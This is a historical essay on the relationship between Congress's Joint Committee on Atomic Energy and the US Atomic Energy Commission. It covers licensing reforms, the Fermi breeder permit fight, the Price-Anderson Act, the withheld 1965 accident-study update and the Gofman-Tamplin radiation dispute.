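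In December 1956 Price and the general counsel, William Mitchell, prepared the Commission's answer. They argued that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers, who wanted to work alongside other scientists on new technology, and would lose daily contact with the Commission's laboratories and specialists. They also argued that a single body should weigh safety against the benefits of atomic power and answer to Congress and the public for the balance it struck. The commissioners agreed, and Strauss wrote to Anderson that atomic energy needed "singleness of administration".

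Toll's study appeared in the spring of 1957. He leaned towards more hearings and published reports, and Congress required both that year. He largely accepted the Commission's case against a separate agency for the time being, finding it "perhaps more persuasive" in 1957 than it would be once companies were producing atomic power commercially. He also discussed a compromise in which a three-member board inside the Commission, appointed by the President, would decide licensing cases.

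The Commission then gradually separated the two functions. In December 1957 it replaced Price's division with a Division of Licensing and Regulation, which had no promotional duties but still reported to the general manager. In November 1959 it put an assistant general manager in charge of all regulatory work. This formally gave regulation a higher rank but also put another official between Price and the commissioners.

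In early 1961 Loren Olson, a commissioner and former general counsel, proposed a more substantial change: a director of regulation who would answer directly to the five commissioners. Thirteen officers already reported to the general manager, and Olson thought it wrong in principle for officials with promotional duties to supervise the regulators. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, objected that the change was premature and would duplicate administrative work. The commissioners approved it anyway, partly because they feared that the Joint Committee would otherwise impose something worse, perhaps a separate agency. The change took effect in March 1961, with Price as director.

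The new director had limited authority. The same five commissioners still decided both promotional and regulatory policy. Walker notes that the director could advise on the safety of the Commission's own reactors but had no jurisdiction over them. In June 1963 the regulatory staff moved from the Commission's headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to an office building in Bethesda because Germantown was short of space.

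The Joint Committee's staff published a second study in March 1961, at the same time as a University of Michigan study by two former Commission lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, who had concluded that only complete separation was acceptable. The committee's staff thought this too extreme while atomic power was still at an early stage. They thought the most serious weakness was that the hearing examiners were lawyers, so no technically qualified body reviewed the Commission staff's findings. They proposed a full-time licensing board of two technical experts and one specialist in administrative hearings. The commissioners would not be able to overturn the board's decisions.

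The Joint Committee asked industrial leaders and university professors for their opinions and received thirty-three replies, few of which supported a separate agency. When a reporter asked Kennedy about the Michigan study, he said he saw a "fair balance" between development and regulation. In 1962 Congress authorised licensing boards, but they were weaker than the committee's staff had wanted, because the commissioners would choose the boards' members and could review their decisions.

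In 1954, when there were few experts and no commercial reactors, it was reasonable to argue that the industry was too young for a separate agency. The argument was also easy to repeat, because nobody had agreed on how to tell when the industry had matured. Toll came closest to offering a test when he suggested that the case for a separate agency would be stronger once commercial production began.

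### Safety research and the rush of orders

The 1961 reorganisation gave Price the units for licensing, inspection, and health and safety, but left research on reactor safety under the Division of Reactor Development. This was probably for the same reason Mitchell and Price had given in 1956 for keeping a single agency, which was that the engineers, laboratories and test reactors were already there. Experiments on reactor behaviour were also useful to both designers and regulators, so a second research programme would have looked wasteful.

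This arrangement made the regulators depend on a promotional division for much of their evidence when they had very little. In 1956, when Price and a deputy planned a study of the consequences of a major reactor accident, they admitted that in many areas they could make only "intelligent guesses".

In November 1962 the Commission told Kennedy that nuclear power was "on the threshold" of competing with conventional power where fuel was most expensive, and that it might provide half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. Walker thinks the Commission had little evidence that nuclear power was about to become competitive. But utilities were soon ordering reactors much faster than even optimists had expected. In 1967 Philip Sporn, a former president of the American Electric Power Service Corporation, called this surge in orders the "great bandwagon market".

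Until then the regulators had reviewed only a few small plants, and their method suited that workload. One or two reviewers took responsibility for each application and held long informal meetings with the company before it formally applied. The Reactor Safeguards Committee then made its own review, and a public hearing followed. Under the 1962 law the committee still had to examine every new power reactor both before construction and before operation, and its members had other jobs.

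Each new order added to this work, and the reactors were getting larger. Among the early commercial stations, Yankee produced about 140 megawatts and Dresden, near Chicago, about 180. By 1962 the Commission was asking for at least 400, and the plants that utilities ordered later in the decade were much larger than the early ones. Reviewers therefore had more cases and less operating experience that applied to them. The Commission as a whole had about 7,200 employees in 1969, only about 500 more than in 1952.

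## How did the committee and the Commission strengthen each other?

The Commission needed laws, money and protection from people who wanted to cut its programmes. The Joint Committee wanted information and a say in decisions before they were made. Each could supply what the other needed, so both did better by cooperating for most of the period from 1947 to the early 1970s. *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1982) described the two as working "symbiotically" and the committee as aggressive and expansionist. This description fits the relationship as a whole, but it leaves out several years in the 1950s when leading committee members fought bitterly with the Commission's chairman.

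### What each side gave the other

The relationship depended on secrecy. Few members of Congress outside the committee could see atomic secrets, so few could judge whether a new reactor or weapons plant was worth its cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Green and Rosenthal thought Congress relied somewhat more on the Joint Committee's judgement than on that of other committees. They also found that the committee and the executive branch tended to settle important questions by negotiating with each other, without public discussion or congressional debate.

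The committee used this position to defend the Commission, at first mostly against the House Appropriations Committee and later against the White House too. Agencies normally had to accept the decisions of the Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office, on their spending requests, but the committee could put a project the Bureau had rejected into the Commission's yearly authorisation bill. Maize wrote in Power Magazine that the Commission "invariably" enlisted the committee when an administration wanted to redirect or close a failing programme. "Invariably" is probably too strong, since Strauss often sided with the President when he chaired the Commission, but it did happen.

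In return, the Commission consulted the committee before making decisions. Senator Clinton Anderson said in 1958 that the two bodies discussed the Commission's programme almost every week. They usually settled their differences before a bill reached the floor, which helps explain why other members of Congress rarely amended those bills. As early as 1953, TIME's *Dangerous Deadlock* called the committee "an effective board of directors" for the atomic programme. Like directors who have approved a plan, the committee was badly placed to investigate programmes it had helped to design.

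The committee could also punish a Commission that did not cooperate, as its senators showed at the first confirmation hearings. Truman had chosen four registered Republicans and an independent, and Mazuzan and Walker say he was proud that the nominees were non-partisan. The independent was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity producer in the South. TIME's *8 to 1* reports that the senators approved him as the Commission's first chairman after six weeks of bitter hearings.

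The committee also insisted on having the final say when the Commission reorganised its staff. The commissioners gave regulation its own director in 1961 partly because they feared the committee. The committee kept its final say over reorganisations until 1973, when Dixy Lee Ray, the Commission's chairman, defied it.

Some people worked for both the committee and the Commission. James Ramey joined the Commission as a lawyer in its early days and worked on the contract for the first nuclear submarine. In 1956 he became the committee's executive director, its most senior staff job. After he had spent six years helping to oversee the Commission, President Kennedy nominated him in 1962 to help run it as a commissioner, and he stayed until 1973. Maize quotes a 1974 *New York Times* article that called him the "single most influential member of the commission in the past decade".

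The committee's members had good reasons to stay. They did not have to give up another assignment to serve, and many came from states where the Commission had big sites. Seven of the nine representatives on the membership list that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published in August 1974 came from California, Illinois, Washington, Idaho and New Mexico, each of which had a large Commission laboratory or plant. Maize says members took great care that atomic spending reached their own states and districts. Green and Rosenthal agreed that a member would try to get his state a fair share of contracts, but found that geography seldom divided the committee. This makes sense, because members have little reason to fight over shares of the spending while the total is growing.

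If the joint committee ignored outsiders' concerns about the Commission, no other committee in Congress had the authority to take them up. On 2 July 1958, while the senators were questioning John McCone, the President's choice to succeed Strauss, Anderson read out a telegram in which the Los Angeles chapter of the Federation of American Scientists asked whether McCone would accept and encourage critical evaluation of the Commission. James Patterson, a Republican representative from Connecticut, called the questions unfair and said the Commission should not face criticism "at every turn of the road". Senator Bourke Hickenlooper wanted the scientists' names. Anderson defended their right to ask, and McCone said he would support further evaluation if it was in order. The scientists got a hearing because one member of the committee was sympathetic.

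### From 1947 to 1954

The exchange took several years to develop. Apart from the hearings on Lilienthal, the committee was fairly passive until late 1949. Shortly after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the committee began to press the Commission to expand.

H. L. Nieburg, a political scientist who studied the committee's relations with the Eisenhower administration, reported that the committee had received credit for the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and for saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it. Between May 1950 and January 1952 the government approved eight new reactors to make weapons material, five at Savannah River in South Carolina and three at Hanford. The committee wanted this kind of growth, but the Korean War, which began in June 1950, would probably have led to much of it anyway.

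The committee briefly lost ground in early 1953, when its senators and representatives could not agree on a chairman. The deadlock had lasted ten weeks when TIME reported on it. Strauss became the Commission's chairman that summer. According to POWER, Hickenlooper had suggested him for the job, and the Senate confirmed him three days after Eisenhower nominated him. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the committee had little reason to expect trouble from him.

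### Strauss against Anderson

The Democrats won back Congress in November 1954, and Anderson became the committee's chairman in January 1955. He already disliked Strauss. In 1953 Strauss had opposed plans for the Tennessee Valley Authority to sell electricity to the Commission's plants, and he had refused to support the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer against charges of disloyalty. Richard Baker, the Senate's historian, thought Anderson's bitterness came mainly from his conviction that Congress must take part in the work of executive agencies. Strauss believed that some of his work was none of Congress's business.

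Strauss was also the President's personal adviser on atomic energy, a role committee members called his "second hat". He withheld some information from the committee because he thought sharing it would make it impossible to advise the President in confidence. Representative Chet Holifield said the other commissioners could outvote Strauss, who could then go to the President as his adviser and get their decision reversed. Holifield insisted that this had "actually happened". Anderson said that when the committee asked why no other commissioner had told it about something, it learned that Strauss had received the information as presidential adviser and kept it from his colleagues.

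Congress responded in 1955 with a clause guaranteeing every commissioner equal access to information. Eisenhower called the clause unnecessary in his *Statement by the President Upon Signing H.R. 7684* but signed the bill, as Strauss had recommended.

The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," but this did not settle the quarrel because someone still had to decide when to inform it. Anderson complained that the administration had negotiated with Britain for months over sharing atomic secrets before the committee heard about it. The committee then had thirty days to respond. It asked about British security but did not receive the report in time. The administration made the transfer even though the committee had unanimously urged careful consideration in writing.

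Strauss declined Eisenhower's offer of another term. The Congressional Research Service dates this to late 1958, but it must have been earlier, because Eisenhower nominated McCone on 6 June and Strauss's term ended on 30 June. In June 1959 the Senate rejected Strauss as Secretary of Commerce, with Anderson leading the opposition. Nieburg thought the committee had succeeded in its claim to make policy because the executive branch was unable or unwilling to make an effective counterclaim. Strauss had tried to make one, and he lost a cabinet seat because of it.

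### Did they fight over speed or over safety?

The conflicts of 1955 to 1958 are the best evidence that the committee did not simply do what the Commission wanted. The committee's leading Democrats attacked the Commission's chairman in public for years and changed the law to limit his power. But most of the quarrels were about who should control the programme and how fast it should grow, so they are weaker evidence that these Democrats acted as a check on nuclear power.

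The biggest legislative fight was over the Gore-Holifield bill of 1956, which would have had the government build large demonstration power reactors itself. Strauss wanted private companies to take the lead. According to the Commission's official historians, Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl, quoted in Atomic Insights' *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy*, the House rejected the bill by twelve votes on 24 July after seven hours of debate. Twenty-seven Democrats sided with the Republicans and another twenty-seven did not vote. Sterling Cole, a former chairman of the Joint Committee, led the push for amendments that the administration favoured. The committee had split largely along party lines, but both sides wanted nuclear power stations.

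There were exceptions. The committee wanted more caution about giving secrets to Britain, though its worry was spies, not accidents. Anderson's 1956 protest over the breeder reactor near Detroit did involve safety, and it led to David Toll's study, so the quarrel with Strauss had at least one useful result for safety. But on most of these issues, anyone who wanted fewer reactors or stricter regulation would have found few allies on either side.

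### McCone's assurances

The printed transcript of McCone's public hearing before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows much of what its members wanted from a new chairman of the Commission. Anderson asked whether he would keep the committee fully and currently informed. McCone said the law required it, and offered to work out ground rules that would carry out the clause "to your complete satisfaction". Anderson and Holifield also warned him against becoming the President's adviser as well as chairman. He made no promise, and said he did not expect the question to arise.

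Nieburg wrote that McCone gave his assurances in closed sessions as well as in public. The public ones were fairly mild, so if he made a stronger pledge, he probably made it in private.

The senators did look into conflicts of interest. McCone owned shares in Dow Chemical and Tennessee Gas Transmission, which both had large contracts with the Commission, and he agreed to sell them after Anderson said he should. Anderson also pressed him at length on whether scientists could criticise government policy without fear. But in two hours nobody asked him about reactor safety or licensing, though Anderson asked whether he had "any fixed conviction we should not increase" plutonium production.

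Anderson also complained that companies were hiring away the Commission's best people. The director of reactor development, Kenneth Davis, had just resigned to join the engineering firm Bechtel, whose owners had once been McCone's business partners. Anderson asked McCone whether he thought this was significant, but mostly treated the departures as a loss of talent and did not ask whether officials who hoped for jobs in the industry might go easy on it.

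McCone kept the committee happy. According to the Eisenhower Library, he "inherited a bad relationship" and tried to improve it, partly by briefing the committee on Soviet nuclear capabilities. Nieburg found him repeatedly willing to join the committee in developing and managing the Commission's programmes, even against the President's budget policies. Green and Rosenthal called 1958 to 1960 relatively calm, with the committee entrenching its position against little opposition from the executive branch.

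### The Hanford reactor

On the day of McCone's hearing, the committee was sending Congress an authorisation bill that included $145 million for a new plutonium reactor at Hanford. The older Hanford reactors drew cooling water from the Columbia River and returned it after a single pass. The new one would keep its cooling water under pressure in a closed loop, and that water could heat a second loop to make steam for generating electricity.

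Cooler water was better for making plutonium because fuel failed more often as the water got hotter. But generating electricity required hotter water, so the design was a compromise.

The Commission had wavered on the idea. The American Nuclear Society's *Hanford One* says that as early as 1953 the Commission's studies found such a reactor feasible and potentially economic. By 1955 the Commission had dropped the idea because Eisenhower wanted peaceful reactors kept separate from weapons. In May 1956 it asked General Electric, which ran Hanford, to study the idea again. It then sent the committee a preliminary design report. The Commission's progress report *Special Nuclear Materials* says the design report covered options from a plutonium-only reactor to one that would also produce a lot of electricity.

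The Commission asked the Bureau of the Budget for $120 million, although Anderson did not think the commissioners were unanimous. The Bureau evidently did not agree to the request. The committee put $145 million in its bill anyway, and Congress approved it. Anderson said the military had shown the need for more plutonium in repeated appearances before the committee. Very few people in Congress could check his claim, because the figures were secret.

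About $25 million of the money was for features that would let the Commission add electricity generation later. Wilfrid Johnson, general manager at Hanford for the contractor, General Electric, wrote the Commission two firm letters in 1958 warning of difficulties. He thought that whether the electricity would pay for itself depended on assumptions only the government could make, such as how much of the reactor's cost to charge to weapons. The company also sold equipment to utilities and did not want to run one. The pressure for the project came from the committee rather than the contractor, and especially from committee member Senator Henry Jackson of Washington State, where Hanford is.

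The committee had a much harder time getting the generating plant, which would cost about $95 million more and revived an old quarrel over whether the government should compete with private power companies. Representative Craig Hosmer, a Republican on the committee, polled twenty-five power experts. About two-thirds thought the plant would make no substantial contribution to civilian technology, and about 85 per cent thought other projects would be a better use of the money. His questions were leading, however. In 1961 Congress voted against federal money for the plant.

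The Commission then arranged for a group of public utilities in Washington State to build the plant with money from bonds and to buy the steam. Holifield, who now chaired the committee, argued that the 1954 Act already allowed this without another vote. The Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, disagreed, so the question went back to the committee. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Utility Proposal for Powerplant Addition to Hanford New Production Reactor* (1962) records its hearing of 10 July. Holifield chaired the hearing, Ramey was executive director, and the members present included Jackson and Jack Westland, a representative from Washington State. Congress approved the plan that year.

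The committee got the plutonium reactor quickly because its members were united and nobody else knew much about the subject. It lost the first vote on electricity because its members disagreed, and because other legislators already had strong views about public power. The reactor was finished in 1964 and the generating plant in 1966. By then the military need for plutonium, which the committee had thought clear in 1958, had passed. The country had too much plutonium, and the Commission was closing older reactors.

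Green and Rosenthal thought the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy if Congress had used ordinary committees. The Hanford case supports this view, since an ordinary committee would have found it harder to push through a reactor that the Bureau of the Budget had not approved.

### Two members who objected

Hosmer had once been a lawyer for the Commission, and he supported nuclear power. In 1960 he told the House that there was "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policy matters the committee should decide and which the Commission should. Sometimes, he said, even the line between policy and administration was unclear. He wanted Congress to settle this by "force of law rather than force of personalities and customs".

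Hosmer's complaint was that when a decision the two bodies had made together went wrong, it was hard to say which of them was responsible. The informal arrangement also had a drawback for supporters of nuclear power. *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* argued that, because the committee worked largely outside legislation and behind closed doors, Congress never passed a law committing the country to nuclear power as its main future source of electricity.

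As a former Secretary of the Air Force and a veteran of the Armed Services Committee, Senator Stuart Symington was used to close relations between legislators and the military, but the Joint Committee still shocked him when he joined it in 1971. He thought it was too close to both the Commission and the Pentagon, and its staff seemed to be allied with the Navy's promoters of nuclear submarines. He was especially disturbed by the "most unbelievable influence" of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, over a committee that was supposed to examine his requests for billions of dollars.

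The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) names Symington as the sponsor of that year's bill to share nuclear information with the rest of Congress. He had served on the Joint Committee for about three years by then.

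## What happened when safety and promotion conflicted?

The Joint Committee sometimes attacked the Commission over safety, most fiercely in 1956 over a reactor planned for the shore of Lake Erie near Detroit. That dispute led to the public hearings and published safety reports that critics of nuclear power later relied on. But in 1965, some of the same people helped the Commission keep a frightening accident study from the public.

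### The Fermi reactor

The reactor was a fast breeder, which turns the common form of uranium into plutonium and can make more fuel than it burns. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, wanted to build it at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo, and name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Liquid sodium would carry away the heat. It does this well without high pressure, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

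The Commission had run only one small experimental breeder, in Idaho. On 29 November 1955 part of the reactor's fuel melted during a test. The scientists knew this might happen and had planned to shut the reactor down quickly, but the operator misunderstood a signal and used the slow control rods instead of the fast ones. The accident took about two seconds. The reactor had also shown a positive temperature coefficient under some conditions, meaning the chain reaction sped up as the fuel got hotter. Designers want a reactor to slow itself down when it overheats.

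The Reactor Safeguards Committee, a group of outside experts, reviewed the Detroit plans and wrote to the general manager on 6 June 1956. They had seen no proof that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but they found "insufficient information available at this time" to assure them that it could run there without danger to the public. They also doubted that the Commission's research would supply the answers before the company wanted to start the reactor.

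The letter was a compromise between optimists and pessimists. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the experts' work on fast reactors, told the Commission's staff that he was about 95 per cent confident that experiments would settle the known questions, while some of his colleagues put it nearer 50 per cent. He thought the one serious argument against a licence was that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, and that many of them could be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

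The commissioners and their senior staff knew about the letter in June. The company also knew, because Harold Price, the head of licensing, gave it a copy. The Joint Committee and the state of Michigan did not know about it.

The experts' secret conclusions came out through a different committee, House Appropriations. On 28 June its chairman, Clarence Cannon, berated Strauss for building reactors too slowly. Strauss replied that the Detroit company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend, although the Commission had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read the experts' conclusions to Cannon's subcommittee to show that the Commission needed more research money. He also went to Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, who wrote in his memoirs that Murray thought the Commission "intended to ignore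 the signs of danger".

Anderson asked for the letter. The Commission sent it on 13 July but asked the committee to keep it "administratively confidential". Ramey, then the committee's staff director, sent it back the same day. Anderson told Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, what was in it, but the Commission refused to give Williams a copy. In October the Commission published the letter and admitted that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake, because the company had received the letter months earlier.

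The commissioners met to decide on the permit on 1 August. Price's staff agreed with the outside experts about what was still unknown, but were more hopeful that the company and the Commission could find the answers during construction. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but feared that waiting would delay "a very important program". Three commissioners voted for a conditional permit and Murray voted against it. The majority rejected his request to tell the press about the disagreement. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the Safeguards Committee, told the meeting that his views had not changed since June, but a week later he wrote to his colleagues that he thought the conditional permit "temporarily a happy solution", so the Commission did not simply override its experts.

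The Commission issued the permit on 4 August. Anderson accused it of "star chamber" proceedings, a reference to the secret English court, and Holifield called Strauss's conduct "reckless and arrogant". That day they met Ramey and Leo Goodman, a trade union official, in Holifield's office to discuss how to stop the reactor. They judged a lawsuit by the committee itself unrealistic and probably illegal, and Goodman thought a picket line at the ground-breaking would break labour law. Ramey offered the committee staff's informal technical help if the unions challenged the permit. Anderson suggested to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, that he challenge it, and on 31 August three unions asked the Commission to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. This was the first legal challenge to one of the Commission's licences, and the committee that oversaw the Commission had helped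 to organise it.

Safety was only part of the motive. Mazuzan and Walker point out that an election was approaching and the House had just defeated the Gore-Holifield bill for government-built reactors, which the unions and the committee's leading Democrats supported. A union memorandum to Reuther recommended the case as a way to show that Strauss would relax safety requirements to prove that private enterprise could build reactors. Still, the safety objection came from the Commission's own experts, who had no stake in public power. Governor Williams, a Democrat, looked into the issue and accepted his advisers' view that the permit's conditions were adequate.

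### The unions in court

The unions argued that the law required the Commission to find a reactor safe before anyone built it. Once a company had spent millions, they said, the Commission would be under irresistible pressure to let it operate. The Commission replied that a construction permit committed it to nothing and that the company was taking a financial risk "with its eyes wide open". Construction continued during the proceedings, and the Commission rejected the unions' case in a final order in May 1959.

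On 10 June 1960 a federal appeals court declared the permit illegal by two votes to one. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 12 June 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had intended a step-by-step process. The Commission could put off its definitive safety finding until the operating licence, he reasoned, because engineers might solve the remaining problems during construction. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that by the time a plant was finished, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

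Brennan also took the Joint Committee's silence on the two-step procedure as approval by Congress. The committee had criticised other parts of the case but had never tried to change the procedure. Anderson had complained to Archibald Cox, who argued the government's side, that the committee had kept quiet only because the matter was in court. Cox answered that, as he remembered it, Ramey had told him that if the government lost, Congress would have to amend the law to permit two steps. The committee wanted the Commission to be more open, but it needed the two-step licence as much as the Commission did.

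The courts never ruled on whether the reactor was safe. It received its operating licence in December 1965, and on 5 October 1966, during a slow increase in power, two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. According to Walker, engineers took months to find the cause, which was that two pieces of zirconium had broken loose and blocked the flow of sodium. The company had fitted them to disperse molten fuel after an accident, but had not shown them on its construction drawings. The accident bore out Brooks's warning about trivial details but not the worst fears for Detroit, since the radiation stayed local and the public was in no serious danger.

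### The reforms of 1957

Anderson responded to the permit by ordering Toll's study of licensing. When Toll asked for the Safeguards Committee's reports on two other reactors, the Commission refused because it considered internal advice privileged. Ramey told the Commission's staff that the Joint Committee regarded compliance "as a duty rather than a courtesy". Commissioner Vance came to support releasing the reports because he thought ordinary people trusted the Safeguards Committee's outside experts more than they trusted the Commission. McCullough polled the experts by telephone, and they agreed to the release. Strauss sent the reports but insisted that this set no precedent.

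The Commission also tried to make legislation unnecessary. In December 1956 it decided to publish a notice and a staff analysis before issuing a permit, and to give anyone affected fifteen days to request a hearing. Anderson's bill of March 1957 went further, requiring a public hearing on every reactor application and a published report from the Safeguards Committee on each power reactor. The Commission objected that hearings would cause delay and that experts would write less frankly if their reports were published.

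Anderson got his way by adding these provisions to the Price-Anderson bill, which the Commission badly wanted. Fields, the general manager, repeated the objections but advised the commissioners to accept the whole package, and they did. Mazuzan and Walker think the Commission would probably have kept its old procedures if the committee had not investigated.

The reforms let the public read the Safeguards Committee's doubts about a reactor, but the Commission could still overrule them. Holifield proposed on the House floor to forbid the Commission to license any reactor on which the committee had reported adversely, and the House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment. Anderson also expected openness to help the industry, because people would accept reactors more readily if they trusted the way the government licensed them. Francis McCune of General Electric supported his proposals, as did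 the manufacturers' trade association.

### The Price-Anderson Act and the first accident study

Private insurers offered reactor builders up to $60 million in coverage for each reactor, more than they had ever offered against any hazard, but a severe accident might cost far more. McCune told the Joint Committee in March 1957 that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden power station, near Chicago, if Congress did not pass an insurance law.

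Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government added $500 million to the private insurance in return for a modest annual fee from reactor owners. The Act also limited companies' total liability to the public for one accident to this combined coverage, which was $560 million for a large reactor. If the damage was greater, victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

Ramey proposed the $500 million figure, which was not based on any estimate of damage. He later told the historian John Johnson that it was a common-sense compromise between industry representatives who wanted unlimited cover and members of Congress who wanted none (Johnson 1990, *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*). The Commission had also favoured unlimited cover.

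Congress had an estimate of the damage a reactor accident could do. Anderson had asked for one in July 1956, and Brookhaven National Laboratory, which universities ran for the Commission, finished it in March 1957. The report, known as WASH-740, considered a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about thirty miles from a large city. In its worst case, half of the radioactive material in the core escaped into the air. Depending on the weather, the accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage. The highest damage figure was more than twelve times the sum that the Act would provide.

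The report's estimates of how likely such an accident was were much less certain. The few reactor experts who would give a number put the chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Using the most pessimistic of these guesses, and assuming 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, the report calculated an average of three deaths a year. A particular American would then have about a one in fifty million chance of dying from a reactor accident in a given year, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident. But the report warned that the experts' numbers, on which this calculation depended, had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

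The Commission published the study and gave it to the committee in time for the hearings, so neither body hid the danger in 1957, but disclosing it made little difference. Holifield used the study in his dissent from the committee's report to argue that the government might owe billions of dollars. In the House debate he said he was worried about "a danger to human lives". The House had trouble keeping a quorum and passed the bill on a voice vote.

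### The update of 1964 and 1965

The Act covered only reactors licensed within ten years, and by 1964 the Commission and the industry wanted Congress to extend it. Holifield had dropped his opposition and now favoured the industry's insurance, though he still had some doubts. At a hearing that year he asked, almost in passing, whether the Commission would update the Brookhaven study. Ramey, by then a commissioner, said it would.

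Brookhaven went back to work under Kenneth Downes, who had directed the 1957 study. Clifford Beck, a physicist and the deputy director of regulation, chaired a steering committee of Commission staff. Some members expected better results this time, because engineers had learned a lot about reactors and had added new safety equipment. But the utilities were now planning far larger plants, which would contain far more radioactive material. Brookhaven assumed that the safety equipment failed and the containment building had a large hole in it.

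| | 1957 study | 1964-65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Size of reactor | 100-200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Most deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 (in one early estimate) |
| Most property damage | About $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Chance of a catastrophe, per reactor per year | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion (experts' guesses) | At most 1 in 500 (from operating records) |

The probability in the update looks alarming mostly because data were scarce. A consulting firm Beck hired had records of about 1,500 reactor-years of operation without a catastrophe. If a reactor's chance of a catastrophe were one in 500 each year, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that many reactor-years. The firm could therefore be 95 per cent sure that the true chance was no higher than one in 500, but it could say little about how much lower it was. Its experts believed it was lower. Beck still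 quoted guesses as low as one in a billion.

These results put the Commission in an awkward position. If it assumed that the safety equipment worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would be so small that Congress might see no need for Price-Anderson. If it assumed that the equipment failed, opponents of nuclear power could quote the very high damage estimates. Stanley Szawlewicz, of the division that developed reactors, wrote to colleagues that no statement about how unlikely the accident was would stop "reactor siting antagonists, including the coal lobby", from using the figures.

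Brookhaven soon dropped its casualty estimates, which it considered too uncertain and too emotive. In January 1965 Beck showed the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. The committee asked him to reduce the study to a few general phrases. Commissioner John Palfrey, a lawyer, objected. In March he told his colleagues that the Commission was considering reactors in cities while asking for special insurance, so it seemed to think the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies. He added that withholding the study would make the Commission look even worse.

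The Commission settled on a two-page letter without numbers. Glenn Seaborg, its chairman, showed a draft to Holifield, who approved it. Seaborg sent the letter to the Joint Committee on 18 June 1965. He wrote that a major accident was now less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had found, and that this strengthened the case for extending the Act. Ramey persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, not to report on the study. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a planned reactor in California, asked Palfrey for a copy, Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen did not believe him and accused the Commission of suppression in *The Nation* that October.

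Holifield approved the letter but may not have seen the damage figures, and Walker gives no sign that he had. But he had requested the update himself and was legally entitled to everything the Commission knew. He could have asked for the drafts, which the industry's committee had read, just as Anderson had asked for the Fermi letter.

In the Commission's defence, the update contained no new insight into how reactors fail, and Walker thinks scientists lost nothing vital by not having it. He still concludes that the Commission's commitment to nuclear development had "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". The public lost the chance to learn that a large modern reactor could do far more damage than the one in the published study.

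Congress extended Price-Anderson for ten years in September 1965. The House voted 337 to 30 in favour, and the Senate approved the bill without debate. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer who represented opponents of nuclear plants, and one other person wrote to the Commission about the update. The Commission released the working papers on 25 June.

The committee did improve the Act for the victims of an accident. Under the 1957 version they might have had to prove in a state court that the reactor's owner had been negligent, which could take years. David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, had warned that none of the money might reach them. After hearings in 1966, Congress made reactor owners give up most of their legal defences in a serious accident, so victims would have to prove only that the accident had caused their injury or loss. The Commission then had to define a serious accident, and in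 1968 it set thresholds that included five people killed or in hospital within thirty days. Congress renewed the Act again in 1975, gradually moving the cost to reactor owners, and the government's cover ended in 1982.

### Gofman, Tamplin and the radiation limits

In 1969 two scientists at the Commission's own Livermore laboratory in California attacked its limits on the radiation that nuclear plants could release in normal operation. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, had set up the laboratory's biomedical programme at the Commission's request, and Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, worked with him. In October they told a meeting of engineers in San Francisco that the Commission should cut its limit at least tenfold.

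The limit allowed the population an average of 0.17 rem a year on top of natural and medical exposure, or about 5 rem over thirty years. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and most people receive roughly a tenth of a rem a year from natural sources. Gofman and Tamplin estimated, mainly from studies of Japanese bomb survivors and medical patients, that each rem raised the cancer rate by about 1 per cent. About 320,000 Americans were dying of cancer each year, so a 5 per cent increase would mean 16,000 more deaths a year. They later doubled the figure to 32,000.

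Gofman and Tamplin reached their estimate of 16,000 deaths by assuming that everybody in the country received the full permitted dose, and that harm was proportional to dose even when doses were small. The Commission disputed both assumptions. Nuclear plants exposed even their closest neighbours to a small fraction of the limit, and the average American to almost nothing, so nobody expected the whole population to receive the full dose. Many radiation specialists also thought that the body could repair much of the damage from small doses received slowly. Gofman and Tamplin replied that if the plants released so little, a stricter limit would cost the industry nothing. This was a strong argument for changing the rule, whether or not their estimate was right.

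The Joint Committee took the Commission's side. Gofman had already presented the claims to Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on pollution, which the Joint Committee did not control. When the two scientists appeared before the Joint Committee in early 1970, Holifield was openly hostile. Gofman said years later that Holifield had warned him that the committee had dealt with earlier troublemakers and would deal with him, though this account rests on Gofman's memory. Livermore took away most of Tamplin's staff in 1970. Gofman and Tamplin called this retaliation, which the laboratory denied.

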